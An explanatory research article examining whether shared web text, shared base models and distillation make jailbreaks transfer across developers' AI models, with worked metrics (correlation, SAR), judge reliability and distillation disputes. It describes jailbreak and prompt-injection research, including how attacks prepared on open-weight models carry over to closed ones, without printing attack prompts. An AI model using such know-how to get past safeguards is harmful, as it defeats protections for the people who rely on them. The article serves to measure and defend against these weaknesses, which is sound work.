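# Will shared training data and methods make jailbreaks work across more developers' AI models?

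## The question and the argument behind it

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help building a weapon. Attackers usually develop a jailbreak on one model, but some jailbreaks also work on other companies' models. In 2023, researchers found that attacks developed on freely downloadable models also worked on commercial ones. Developers train on much of the same web text and many of the same public datasets, and some train on the outputs of one another's models. If this makes their models more alike, a jailbreak found on one company's model may come to work on most of the others. But each company also has its own safety training, filters and fixes, which might keep the models' weaknesses different.

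### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, many of them from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

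Post-training is the later and much cheaper training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. They often then train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better answer. This makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

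Models learn to refuse during these steps. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) follows a public recipe called Tülu 3. The recipe mixes three open datasets of safety examples (WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot) with the rest of the training data in the supervised stage, then trains the model on preference pairs. Most leading companies publish far less about how they train models to refuse.

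The product a customer uses includes more than the trained model. Companies put external safeguards around the model (filters or classifiers that check its inputs and outputs), and they keep updating the product after release.

Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights and sell access. Either way, other developers can distill the model, which means training another model (the student) on the outputs of the original (the teacher). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

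### Transfer, and two meanings of "universal"

A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. The attacker develops the jailbreak on a source model and then tries it on a target model. The usual worry involves an open-weight source and a closed target. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) points out that an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on an open model at leisure and then use it immediately on a closed one.

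The word "universal" has two meanings in the literature on jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a jailbreak that unlocks many different harmful requests on one model, with a success rate above 75% in at least one of five areas of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a single input that an attacker aims at many models at once. "Cross-developer jailbreak" is a clearer name for a jailbreak that works on models from several developers.

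The two properties can come apart completely. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts had composed on models from four companies. Of the random ones, 63 passed the 75% threshold on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert ones, 385 and 231 did. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, none passed from either set. So hundreds of these jailbreaks were universal over requests, and not one was universal over requests at all four companies. (The testers left out attacks that adapt to a live target, so their zeros apply to fixed prompts only.)

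### Sharing weights and sharing data

Two companies' models can have a base model in common, or only training data, and these are very different situations.

A company that wants a chat model without the cost of pretraining can download an open-weight model and post-train it further. It is unsurprising when jailbreaks transfer between models with the same base weights. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks made on a released model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than jailbreaks made on unrelated models do. A survey that counts five descendants of one release as five models will therefore overstate how readily jailbreaks transfer. The open question is whether jailbreaks transfer between models that their developers pretrained independently, from different starting weights, on data that may overlap heavily.

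Chang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two situations. They used base models from an earlier project, which had trained three models on each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 chat models of one billion parameters each. Each chat model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the researchers then correlated how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

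| What the two models share | Correlation of weaknesses | Near-certain jailbreaks that stay near-certain on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

("Near-certain" means that the prompt worked at least nine times in ten.)

The correlation between two models' weaknesses fell by 0.173 when they no longer shared a base model, and by only another 0.032 when they no longer shared pretraining data either. Models pretrained separately on the same text therefore had weaknesses that matched only slightly better than those of models pretrained on different text. The data did affect how often a model broke, with the choice of dataset accounting for about half of the variation in overall vulnerability. On this evidence, shared data could make many models vulnerable without giving them the same weaknesses.

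This result counts against the idea that overlapping web text produces common jailbreaks, but less than it may seem to. All 150 models had the same architecture, and in this comparison they all had the same safety examples, so even the models with "nothing" in common, whose correlation was 0.779, still shared a lot. None of the models was distilled from another, and each had only one billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial flagship model. Strong jailbreaks still transferred, because the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on a model with a different dataset and a different pretraining run.

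Distillation is an unusual form of shared data. A student model starts from its own base weights and learns from text written by another model, the teacher. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The Qwen and Llama versions share a teacher but not a base model, and an experiment on overlapping web text cannot show the effect of a shared teacher.

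### The argument for more cross-developer jailbreaks

The case for expecting more of them has four premises:

1. Developers' training data and methods increasingly overlap.
2. This overlap makes their models more alike.
3. Models that are alike fail to the same inputs.
4. Private post-training, external safeguards and patching do not cancel the effect.

Therefore cross-developer jailbreaks become more common.

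Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue for much of this. They say the various products share a "deceptively narrow technical stack" of overlapping pretraining data, nearly identical architectures, common post-training recipes and, lately, distillation from a few leading models. They fear a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one fault affects most of them.

The argument depends on what "alike" means. Two models can be alike in the prose they write, in the questions they get wrong, or in their representations, which are the vectors of numbers a model computes internally for an input. Evidence that chatbots increasingly sound the same supports premise 2 in the first sense. If premise 3 is true only of representations, that evidence does not support the conclusion.

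The conclusion is also a claim about a trend. If developers' data already overlapped in 2023 about as much as it ever will, similarity between models could still cause transfer, but transfer would stay high without rising. Transfer could also rise for other reasons, such as attackers getting better tools, so a rise alone would not show that the argument is right.

### The opposing view

Those who doubt the conclusion can accept that base models are converging, because models learn to refuse later, in post-training. Each company does this training with its own policy on what to refuse, its own examples and the attacks its own testers have found, and it keeps most of this private. Two models might therefore represent an English sentence in nearly the same way but refuse different requests. The companies' filters outside the model may also differ, even if their chat models are similar. Companies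 also keep revising their policies, training and filters, so a jailbreak that works at four companies today will keep working at all of them only if it survives changes by four separate teams trying to stop it.

Decent evidence supports this side. Angell and colleagues, whose results favour the idea that similarity between models matters, describe transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training. In tests by Timm and colleagues, the cost of finding a working jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between companies. Weaknesses also changed between versions of the same product. Of the expert-composed jailbreaks, 10 were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, though in each of the other four areas Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

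However, I don't think these differences prove that the underlying models differ. A strong filter can stop a jailbreak that the model behind it would have obeyed, and testing the finished product doesn't show which of them stopped it. The tests are evidence against premise 4, but they barely affect how likely premises 2 and 3 are.

### What would count against each premise

Premise 1, that data and methods increasingly overlap, is hard to check because companies disclose so little. It would be doubtful if companies' training data overlapped less with each generation of models. That could happen if companies came to rely on text they generate themselves or license exclusively, and if they stopped rivals from distilling their models.

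Premise 2 would be false if models that share more training material were no more alike than models that share less. The small gap between 0.811 and 0.779 is roughly this kind of evidence, but only for pretraining data and only for similarity in which jailbreaks work. It doesn't measure the effect of shared preference data or a shared teacher model. The premise would also be weaker if different companies' models stayed as different as before over several years in which their training demonstrably converged.

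A pair of models that measure as similar but break on different prompts would count against premise 3. A later version of the paper by Angell and colleagues, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, lists the possible causes of transfer as a quirk of safety training, an artefact of model families, or something basic about how models represent their inputs, and argues for the last. If transfer came from a quirk of safety training, general similarity between models would be the wrong thing to measure, and convergence of base models would matter much less.

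Premise 3 may also hold for some attacks but not others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* notes that text jailbreaks transfer between language models, while image jailbreaks fail to transfer between models that read both images and text. It proposes that this is because text enters through a shared set of discrete tokens, whereas each model converts images with its own component. If so, two models have to be alike in the part an attack acts on for the attack to transfer.

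The two sides disagree most directly about premise 4. It would be refuted if jailbreaks transferred more and more between different developers' bare models while transfer between the finished products stayed low or fell. Current evidence is mixed. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, still got past safeguards about half the time. Eight months later, two companies' products withstood all 1,500 of the FAR.AI team's jailbreaks and two did not. Timm and colleagues expect the exact wording of a widely circulated jailbreak to become less effective as companies patch against it, but they expect the underlying mechanism to keep working once someone adapts it to a new prompt. If they are right, a study that reuses old public prompts will find less transfer than an attacker who rewrites them will achieve.

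## What "more universal" means and how to measure it

The claim that jailbreaks are becoming more universal could mean that more attacks work on several developers' models, or that a larger share of the attacks that still work on one model also work on others. Either can be true without the other, so two researchers with the same data can reach opposite conclusions by picking different measures.

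### Two models and 100 attacks

Suppose researchers try the same 100 attacks on models A and B. Each model fails on 30 of them, and 24 attacks work on both.

The joint success rate is the share of all attacks that break both models, here 24%. The conditional transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source model that also break the target. With A as the source, that is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

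Neither number shows whether the models' weaknesses are related, because two models will share some failures by chance. If B's failures had nothing to do with A's, B would fail on about 30% of the 30 attacks that break A, which is 9. The actual overlap is 24. A correlation coefficient expresses this excess on a fixed scale, where 0 means that the failures are independent and 1 means that both models fail on exactly the same attacks:

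$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\;p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two failure rates and $p_{AB}$ is the joint rate. In the example this gives (0.24 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.71.

The correlation is useful because a high conditional transfer rate may only reflect that B is weak. If B failed on a random 80 of the 100 attacks, about 80% of the attacks that break A would also break B, but the correlation would be about zero.

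Now suppose both companies patch their models, and each model fails on only 5 of the 100 attacks, 4 of them in common.

| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of each model | 30 | 5 |
| Shared failures | 24 | 4 |
| Shared failures that independence predicts | 9 | 0.25 |
| Conditional transfer rate | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The chance that a randomly chosen attack breaks both models falls from 24% to 4%, but an attack that works on A is exactly as likely as before to work on B. Jailbreaks can therefore become rarer and more shared at the same time. Even whether overlap beyond chance rises or falls depends on how it is measured. The difference between actual and predicted overlap falls from 15 attacks to 3.75, while the ratio rises from 2.7 to 16.

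The argument that shared training leads to shared weaknesses is mainly a prediction about the correlation, but the damage an attacker can do depends more on the joint rate. In this example, patching removed five-sixths of the joint failures and slightly raised the correlation, so both sides of the debate could cite the result as evidence.

### How many attacks it takes to break a group

With more than two models, pairwise numbers don't show what share of the group a single attack breaks. Measuring that share still doesn't show how many more attacks it would take to break the rest. If the best attack breaks 60% of the models, a second attack might break all of the other 40%, or each of those might need a separate attack.

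Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose counting the attacks instead. Their measure, Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR), is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. In symbols, take $M$ models $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and a starting input $x$, such as a harmful request. Let $T_x$ be the set of altered inputs the attacker may use and $S_y$ the set of safe outputs. Each altered input $x'$ breaks some subset of the models:

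$$C(x') = \{\, j : f_j(x') \notin S_y \,\}$$

If the attacker wants to break at least a share $1-\delta$ of the group, then

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V \subseteq T_x}\Big\{\, |V| \;:\; \tfrac{1}{M}\Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge 1-\delta \,\Big\}$$

$V$ is a collection of attacks, the union is the set of models that at least one of them breaks, and the minimum gives the smallest collection that breaks enough models. The definition assumes that a model always gives the same output to the same input. Researchers compute SAR for many starting inputs and average the results. A low value means that a few attacks can break many models.

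A small table makes this easier to see. Here are five models and four attacks, with a cross wherever the attack works.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | × | × | × | | |
| Attack 2 | | | | × | × |
| Attack 3 | | × | × | × | |
| Attack 4 | × | | | × | |

Attacks 1 and 2 together break all five models. No single attack does, and neither does any other pair, so SAR at full coverage is 2/5, or 0.4. An attacker who wants to break only 60% of the models can use attack 1 alone, so SAR at that coverage is 0.2.

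Computer scientists call this the set-cover problem, the problem of finding the fewest subsets from a given collection that together contain every element. Each row of the table is a subset of the models, and the attacker wants as few rows as possible. If the attacker needs only a share of the models, the problem is called partial set cover.

If attack 1, instead of attack 2, breaks D and E, then attack 1 breaks the whole group and SAR at full coverage falls to 0.2. Average success rates cannot show this change, because as many attacks as before still break each model and the average is still 50%.

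SAR also has limitations. In the two-model example, a single attack can break both models before and after patching, so SAR is 0.5 each time (treating the 100 attacks as variations on one request). SAR depends on whether a shared attack exists, not on how rare such attacks are. A low value also doesn't prove that models resemble each other, since five models with no safety training would all comply with the plain request and get the lowest possible score. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues set SAR to 1 when no collection of attacks breaks enough models, so a score of 1 can mean either that every model needs its own attack or that the attacks broke too few models.

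Counting descendants of one release as separate models also distorts SAR. Suppose five fine-tuned copies of model A are added to the original table and inherit its weaknesses. Attacks 1 and 2 still break every model, but the group now has ten models, so SAR drops from 0.4 to 0.2 even though no developer has changed anything.

### Estimating the number

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large groups. In practice, nobody has the full table either, because there are far too many possible attacks to list, and researchers learn which models an attack breaks only by finding the attack and trying it.

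Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy estimate. They search for one input that breaks as many of the models as possible, cross those models off, and search again against the rest until they have broken the required share. If a search against all the remaining models breaks none of them, they try one model alone, and set it aside if that fails too. The resulting number of attacks, $\hat{k}$, can't be smaller than the true minimum $k^*$, but it can be larger. In the table above, attacks 1 and 3 both break three models. A search that starts with attack 3 leaves A and E. No single attack breaks both, so the search ends with three attacks instead of two.

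The paper bounds how bad this can get. Let $\tau$ be the number of models the attacker has to break, and suppose every search finds an attack at least a fraction $\alpha$ as good as the best available one. Then

$$k^* \;\le\; \hat{k} \;\le\; \Big(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\Big)\,k^*$$

This holds because, at any step, the $k^*$ attacks in the ideal collection would together break as many more models as the attacker still needs. At least one of them would therefore break at least $1/k^*$ of that number. The search finds an attack at least $\alpha$ times as good, so each step leaves at most a fraction $1 - \alpha/k^*$ of the number still needed. After roughly $(k^*/\alpha)\ln\tau$ steps, that number is below one and therefore zero, since it is a whole number.

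For groups of realistic size the guarantee is loose. With 20 models, a target of 17 and perfect searches, the estimate could be up to 3.8 times the true value, and with searches half as good as the best, up to 6.7 times. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ either, and the paper treats the theorem as an empirical guide. It is more useful to know that a poor search makes a group look more diverse than it is. If attack tools improve between two studies, the later one can therefore report a lower SAR for the same models.

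### A trial on handwritten digits

Before turning to language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried the measure on small image classifiers that recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. An attack here slightly changes the brightness of the pixels, up to a fixed limit, and succeeds when a classifier's answer differs from its answer to the original image.

The experiment used three groups of 20 classifiers. In the least diverse group, all 20 had the same simple architecture and the same training data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. The middle group kept the architecture but varied the training sample, the distortions applied to the images and other training settings. The most diverse group also mixed architectures, with 16 convolutional networks of several designs and 4 simple ones. From least to most diverse, the groups'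 average accuracy was 98.0%, 98.3% and 99.2%.

The most diverse group required substantially more distinct attacks than the other two when the limit on pixel changes was tight, and still required more when the limit was looser. A good measure of diversity should show this pattern, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate diversity from network type, because the diverse group consisted mostly of convolutional networks and the others had none.

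The second experiment keeps the architectures fixed. The team took the diverse group and trained all 20 classifiers further on 240,000 new digit images, which a single, larger teacher network had labelled. Then they measured how many attacks it took to break 85% of the group, over 1,000 test images. The number fell substantially as the training went on, while the success rate of attacks on individual classifiers barely moved. The classifiers were about as easy to break as before, but the same attacks now broke more of them. (The team later reports a similar pattern in language models.)

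This shows that a group of models can become more fragile in a way that testing each model separately would miss. The cause is less clear because the experiment as described has no comparison group trained on the same 240,000 images with their original labels, so the shared images may have contributed to the drop as well as the shared teacher. The attackers could also see the internals of all 20 classifiers and search for attacks against them jointly, which nobody outside the companies can do with closed commercial models.

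### What counts as a success

All these measures begin with a table of successes and failures, and in most studies another program, the judge, decides which attempts succeeded. Many judges count too many responses as successes. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4, and found that the model hadn't refused but its responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

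Their own judge, StrongREJECT, first asks whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 0 to 1 how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compares judges against human ratings of 1,361 responses, using the median of five people's ratings for each. On the same scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only searches for stock refusal phrases overrated the responses by an average of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT.

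The gap exists partly because jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. When Souly and colleagues applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, the ones that were best at preventing refusals on harmful requests also tended to lower GPT-4o's exam scores. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss a name and a formula. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, for instance by fine-tuning them, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears:

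$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the jailbroken answers}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The calculation leaves out refusals, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax. Some attacks had almost no tax, while the worst cut maths accuracy by up to 92%, and an attack's success rate was not clearly related to its tax. An attack could therefore stop four companies' models from refusing but get a usable answer from only one, and a lenient judge would still record a cross-developer jailbreak.

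The tax may also be shrinking. Nikolić and colleagues found it about as high in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as in one with 8 billion. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's more recent models and measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Most of those in the later study hide the request in a cipher that weaker models struggle to decode. If the tax does fall as models improve, lenient judges exaggerated the success of early attacks more than they do now, so a trend based on their verdicts will understate any rise in useful transfer.

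A judge's errors can also make equally vulnerable models look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

A judge's mistakes matter most when attacks rarely succeed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges against human labels. The most accurate, JADES, still counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on another. StrongREJECT came second. The patched model from earlier truly fails on 5 attacks in 100. At a false-positive rate of 5.8%, the judge would add five or six false successes from the other 95, so about half of the recorded jailbreaks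 would be wrong. (The rate would probably be lower if most of the failed attacks met plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.) Studies of well-defended models therefore need people to check the recorded successes.

Measured transfer also depends on how many tries each prompt gets. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack got a single response per request and the other got 392. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Angell and colleagues sample ten responses to every prompt and record both the average score, which they call the strength of the jailbreak, and the highest score, which decides whether it succeeded. If the highest score decides, a prompt that works 10% of the time counts as a success about 65% of the time. That rule makes sense for an attacker who is willing to keep trying, but a study that allows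 ten tries on the target model will find more transfer than one that allows a single try, even if the models are the same.

### Where the attacks came from

Researchers mostly test attacks that somebody kept, usually because they worked, rather than a random sample. This selection can distort every measure of sharing.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attacks, a close relative of jailbreaks, hid instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads. The organisers warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the others, which may inflate apparent transfer. They also built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by sampling only from the successful ones. They publicly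 released 95 attacks, chosen because they had worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models, so a test using only this public set would find almost no transfer from Qwen to those models.

The two-model example shows how large the effect can be. Before patching, 36 of the 100 attacks broke at least one model. Suppose an archive keeps only those 36 and drops the other 64. Conditional transfer is still 80%. But each model is broken by 30 of the 36 attacks, so 25 would break both if the outcomes were independent. Only 24 do, and the correlation drops from 0.71 to −0.20. If the archive keeps only attacks that broke both models, conditional transfer rises to 100%. To estimate the correlation, researchers have to keep the failed attacks, and they should fix their list of attacks before looking at the target models.

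### Which way the attack travels

Conditional transfer can differ greatly depending on which model is the source. Suppose model A fails on 30 attacks, model B fails on 60, and 24 of those attacks work on both. The transfer rate is 80% from A to B but 40% from B to A. The joint rate and the correlation don't capture this difference because they are the same in both directions.

Real models show the same pattern. *CCJA* (2025) reports that, among older open-weight models, attacks made on the models with stronger safety training lost at most 5% of their success on weaker ones, while attacks made on the weaker models typically lost about 20% on stronger ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) treats transfer from large models to small ones as a separate question, because a defender might be able to use a small model to catch attacks aimed at a large one.

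Angell and colleagues average transfer in both directions between two models when they relate it to the models' similarity. This is reasonable for their purpose, since similarity is the same in both directions. But an attacker who moves from an open-weight model to a closed one with stronger safety training faces the harder direction, so the average will make transfer look easier than it is.

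## Which parts of training developers share

Premise 1 is that developers' data and methods increasingly overlap. Some kinds of overlap are much easier to check than others. Anyone can download and compare the main public collections of web text, but a company that trains on a rival's outputs has reasons not to disclose it. Because models mostly learn to refuse in post-training, shared preference data or a shared teacher model is more directly relevant to jailbreaks than shared web text is.

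### Web text

Most large public collections of pretraining text come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examines seven of the largest and most popular collections, including C4, FineWeb and RedPajama-V2, all of which start from Common Crawl. Their makers extracted the text of each page, used simple rules to discard unsuitable pages, removed near-duplicates and used classifiers to select the better pages. But they did each step in their own way, and a passage can be traced to its collection fairly reliably, even though none of the seven specialises in a subject.

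Collections drawn from the same source therefore don't necessarily contain the same text, and estimates of overlap depend heavily on how researchers match documents. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked for documents whose full text was identical in different collections. The largest overlaps among three or more collections contained over a million groups of identical documents, but these made up less than 1% of any collection involved.

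Exact matching misses many copies, because a single leftover menu item makes two copies of a page count as different. mC4-en, an English collection about ten times the size of C4, draws on all the crawl data behind C4 and more. If mC4-en contained all of C4, C4's documents would make up roughly 10% of it. Exact matching put the share at 0.04%, and the researchers suspected that formatting differences caused the gap.

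*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared training datasets in languages other than English. The largest overlap was 9.19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Turkish text, which the separate teams behind FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 both kept. In Arabic, FineWeb-2 shared 6.11 billion tokens with CulturaX but only 0.66 billion with C4. Independent filters evidently keep many of the same pages. But these figures are token counts for other languages, so we can't use them to work out what fraction of their English text two companies would share.

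Developers can also avoid the overlap by using other sources or rewriting the text. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed text, much of it from sources other than web crawls. A comparison with FineWeb's top 1,000 web domains found less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names in common. Nvidia built the collection described in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) from 99 Common Crawl scans, but 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic text derived from the originals. Nvidia published the collection, so others can train on it too. A company that kept such text private would share less with its rivals than its use of Common Crawl suggests.

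### Web pages that models wrote

Language models now write a good deal of the web, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones even when no developer chooses this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest scan contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

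The team couldn't simply count the pages that an AI detector flags, because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. The basic correction is short. Let $p$ be the true share of AI pages, $s$ the share of AI pages that the detector catches, $f$ the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, and $q$ the share of all pages that it flags. Then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\text{and so}\quad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

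For example, suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 3% of human-written ones. If it flags 21.5% of all pages, the true share of AI-written pages is (0.215 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 24%.

Visokay and colleagues used a more detailed version of this correction. They ran one detector on every page and a second only on pages with English text, because the second caught only about 15% of AI text in other languages. Pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, helped them estimate $f$, and four collections of labelled text helped them estimate $s$. They let the error rates vary with features such as language, and the interval around the 24% includes the uncertainty about those rates. The estimate of $s$ is probably the least reliable part. If detectors catch text from the newest models less often than they catch the labelled AI text, the true share is higher than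 24%.

AI text is unevenly distributed across the web. It appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages but 17.0% of pages with no English, and on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It also appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains. Less connected sites accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in AI text.

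A developer's training data could therefore contain much more or much less AI text than the web as a whole. The share is higher if the developer selects English pages and lower if it selects well-connected or institutional sites. Combining many years of scans also lowers the share, because early scans had almost no AI text and, judging by the growth rates, only about 11% of pages had any in January 2025.

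Other evidence makes the recent acceleration less certain. Visokay and colleagues cite the firm Graphite's finding that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. If the share among new pages is flat, the AI share of all pages can still rise as new pages dilute older human-written ones, but with steady turnover that rise would slow down rather than accelerate. The two results may differ because Graphite's covers new English articles, while the other covers every kind of page, including old pages since edited with AI.

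The study doesn't identify which models wrote the pages. If a few popular chatbots wrote most of them, which seems likely, every developer that trains on recent web text is training partly on those chatbots' writing. This resembles accidental distillation, but it is probably a weak way to pass on safety behaviour, because web pages such as a roofing company's site are unlikely to contain examples of a model refusing a dangerous request.

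### Deliberate distillation

Some developers distil other companies' models openly. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows others to train on the model's outputs, and DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama. Nvidia used answers from R1 to train its Llama-Nemotron models and released much of the data. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry as saying that some US companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

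Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also describe open models from five developers that members of the public trained further on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude. The attribution is uncertain because the paper names the source model as Claude Opus 4.6 in one place and Opus 4.5 in another, and outsiders can't easily verify where such examples came from. The public release of these retrained models also doesn't mean that the source model's owner agreed to the training. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic and most other leading sellers of closed models ban this kind of distillation.

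In 2026 the US companies accused Chinese developers of very large-scale violations of the ban. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic. In February it accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

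| Accused developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by AI agents, software engineering, long tasks |

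Anthropic says it identified the first three developers with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. In some cases, it says, it also used information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post doesn't include the underlying records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

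OpenAI and Google also describe this practice. In a February letter, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying its models' step-by-step reasoning. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes systems that also generate synthetic data, clean it and use it for preference training. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

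In September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models since at least late 2024. The advisory names six developers, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

Chinese replies mostly defend distillation in general and don't address particular campaigns. The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is a common and neutral technique. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a Chinese industry researcher who described the complaints as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports no immediate response from DeepSeek,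 Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI. At least one large Chinese company, ByteDance, may not have distilled rivals' models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that its founder barred researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result.

If Anthropic's figures are right, the volume is easily large enough to influence post-training, where even 1,000 good examples can help. Several Chinese models would then share a teacher model, in addition to any overlap in their web text. But the companies may not have trained on every exchange, and nobody outside them knows how many they used.

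There is also a gap between copying a model's abilities and copying its refusals. Almost everything in the table concerns reasoning, coding and tool use, and Anthropic itself says that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards. The grading is a possible exception. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. If any of those answers were responses to harmful requests, DeepSeek's model could have learned something about when Claude thinks a model should refuse. Anthropic's account doesn't say that they were. (Whether distillation makes jailbreaks transfer better is a question for experiments.)

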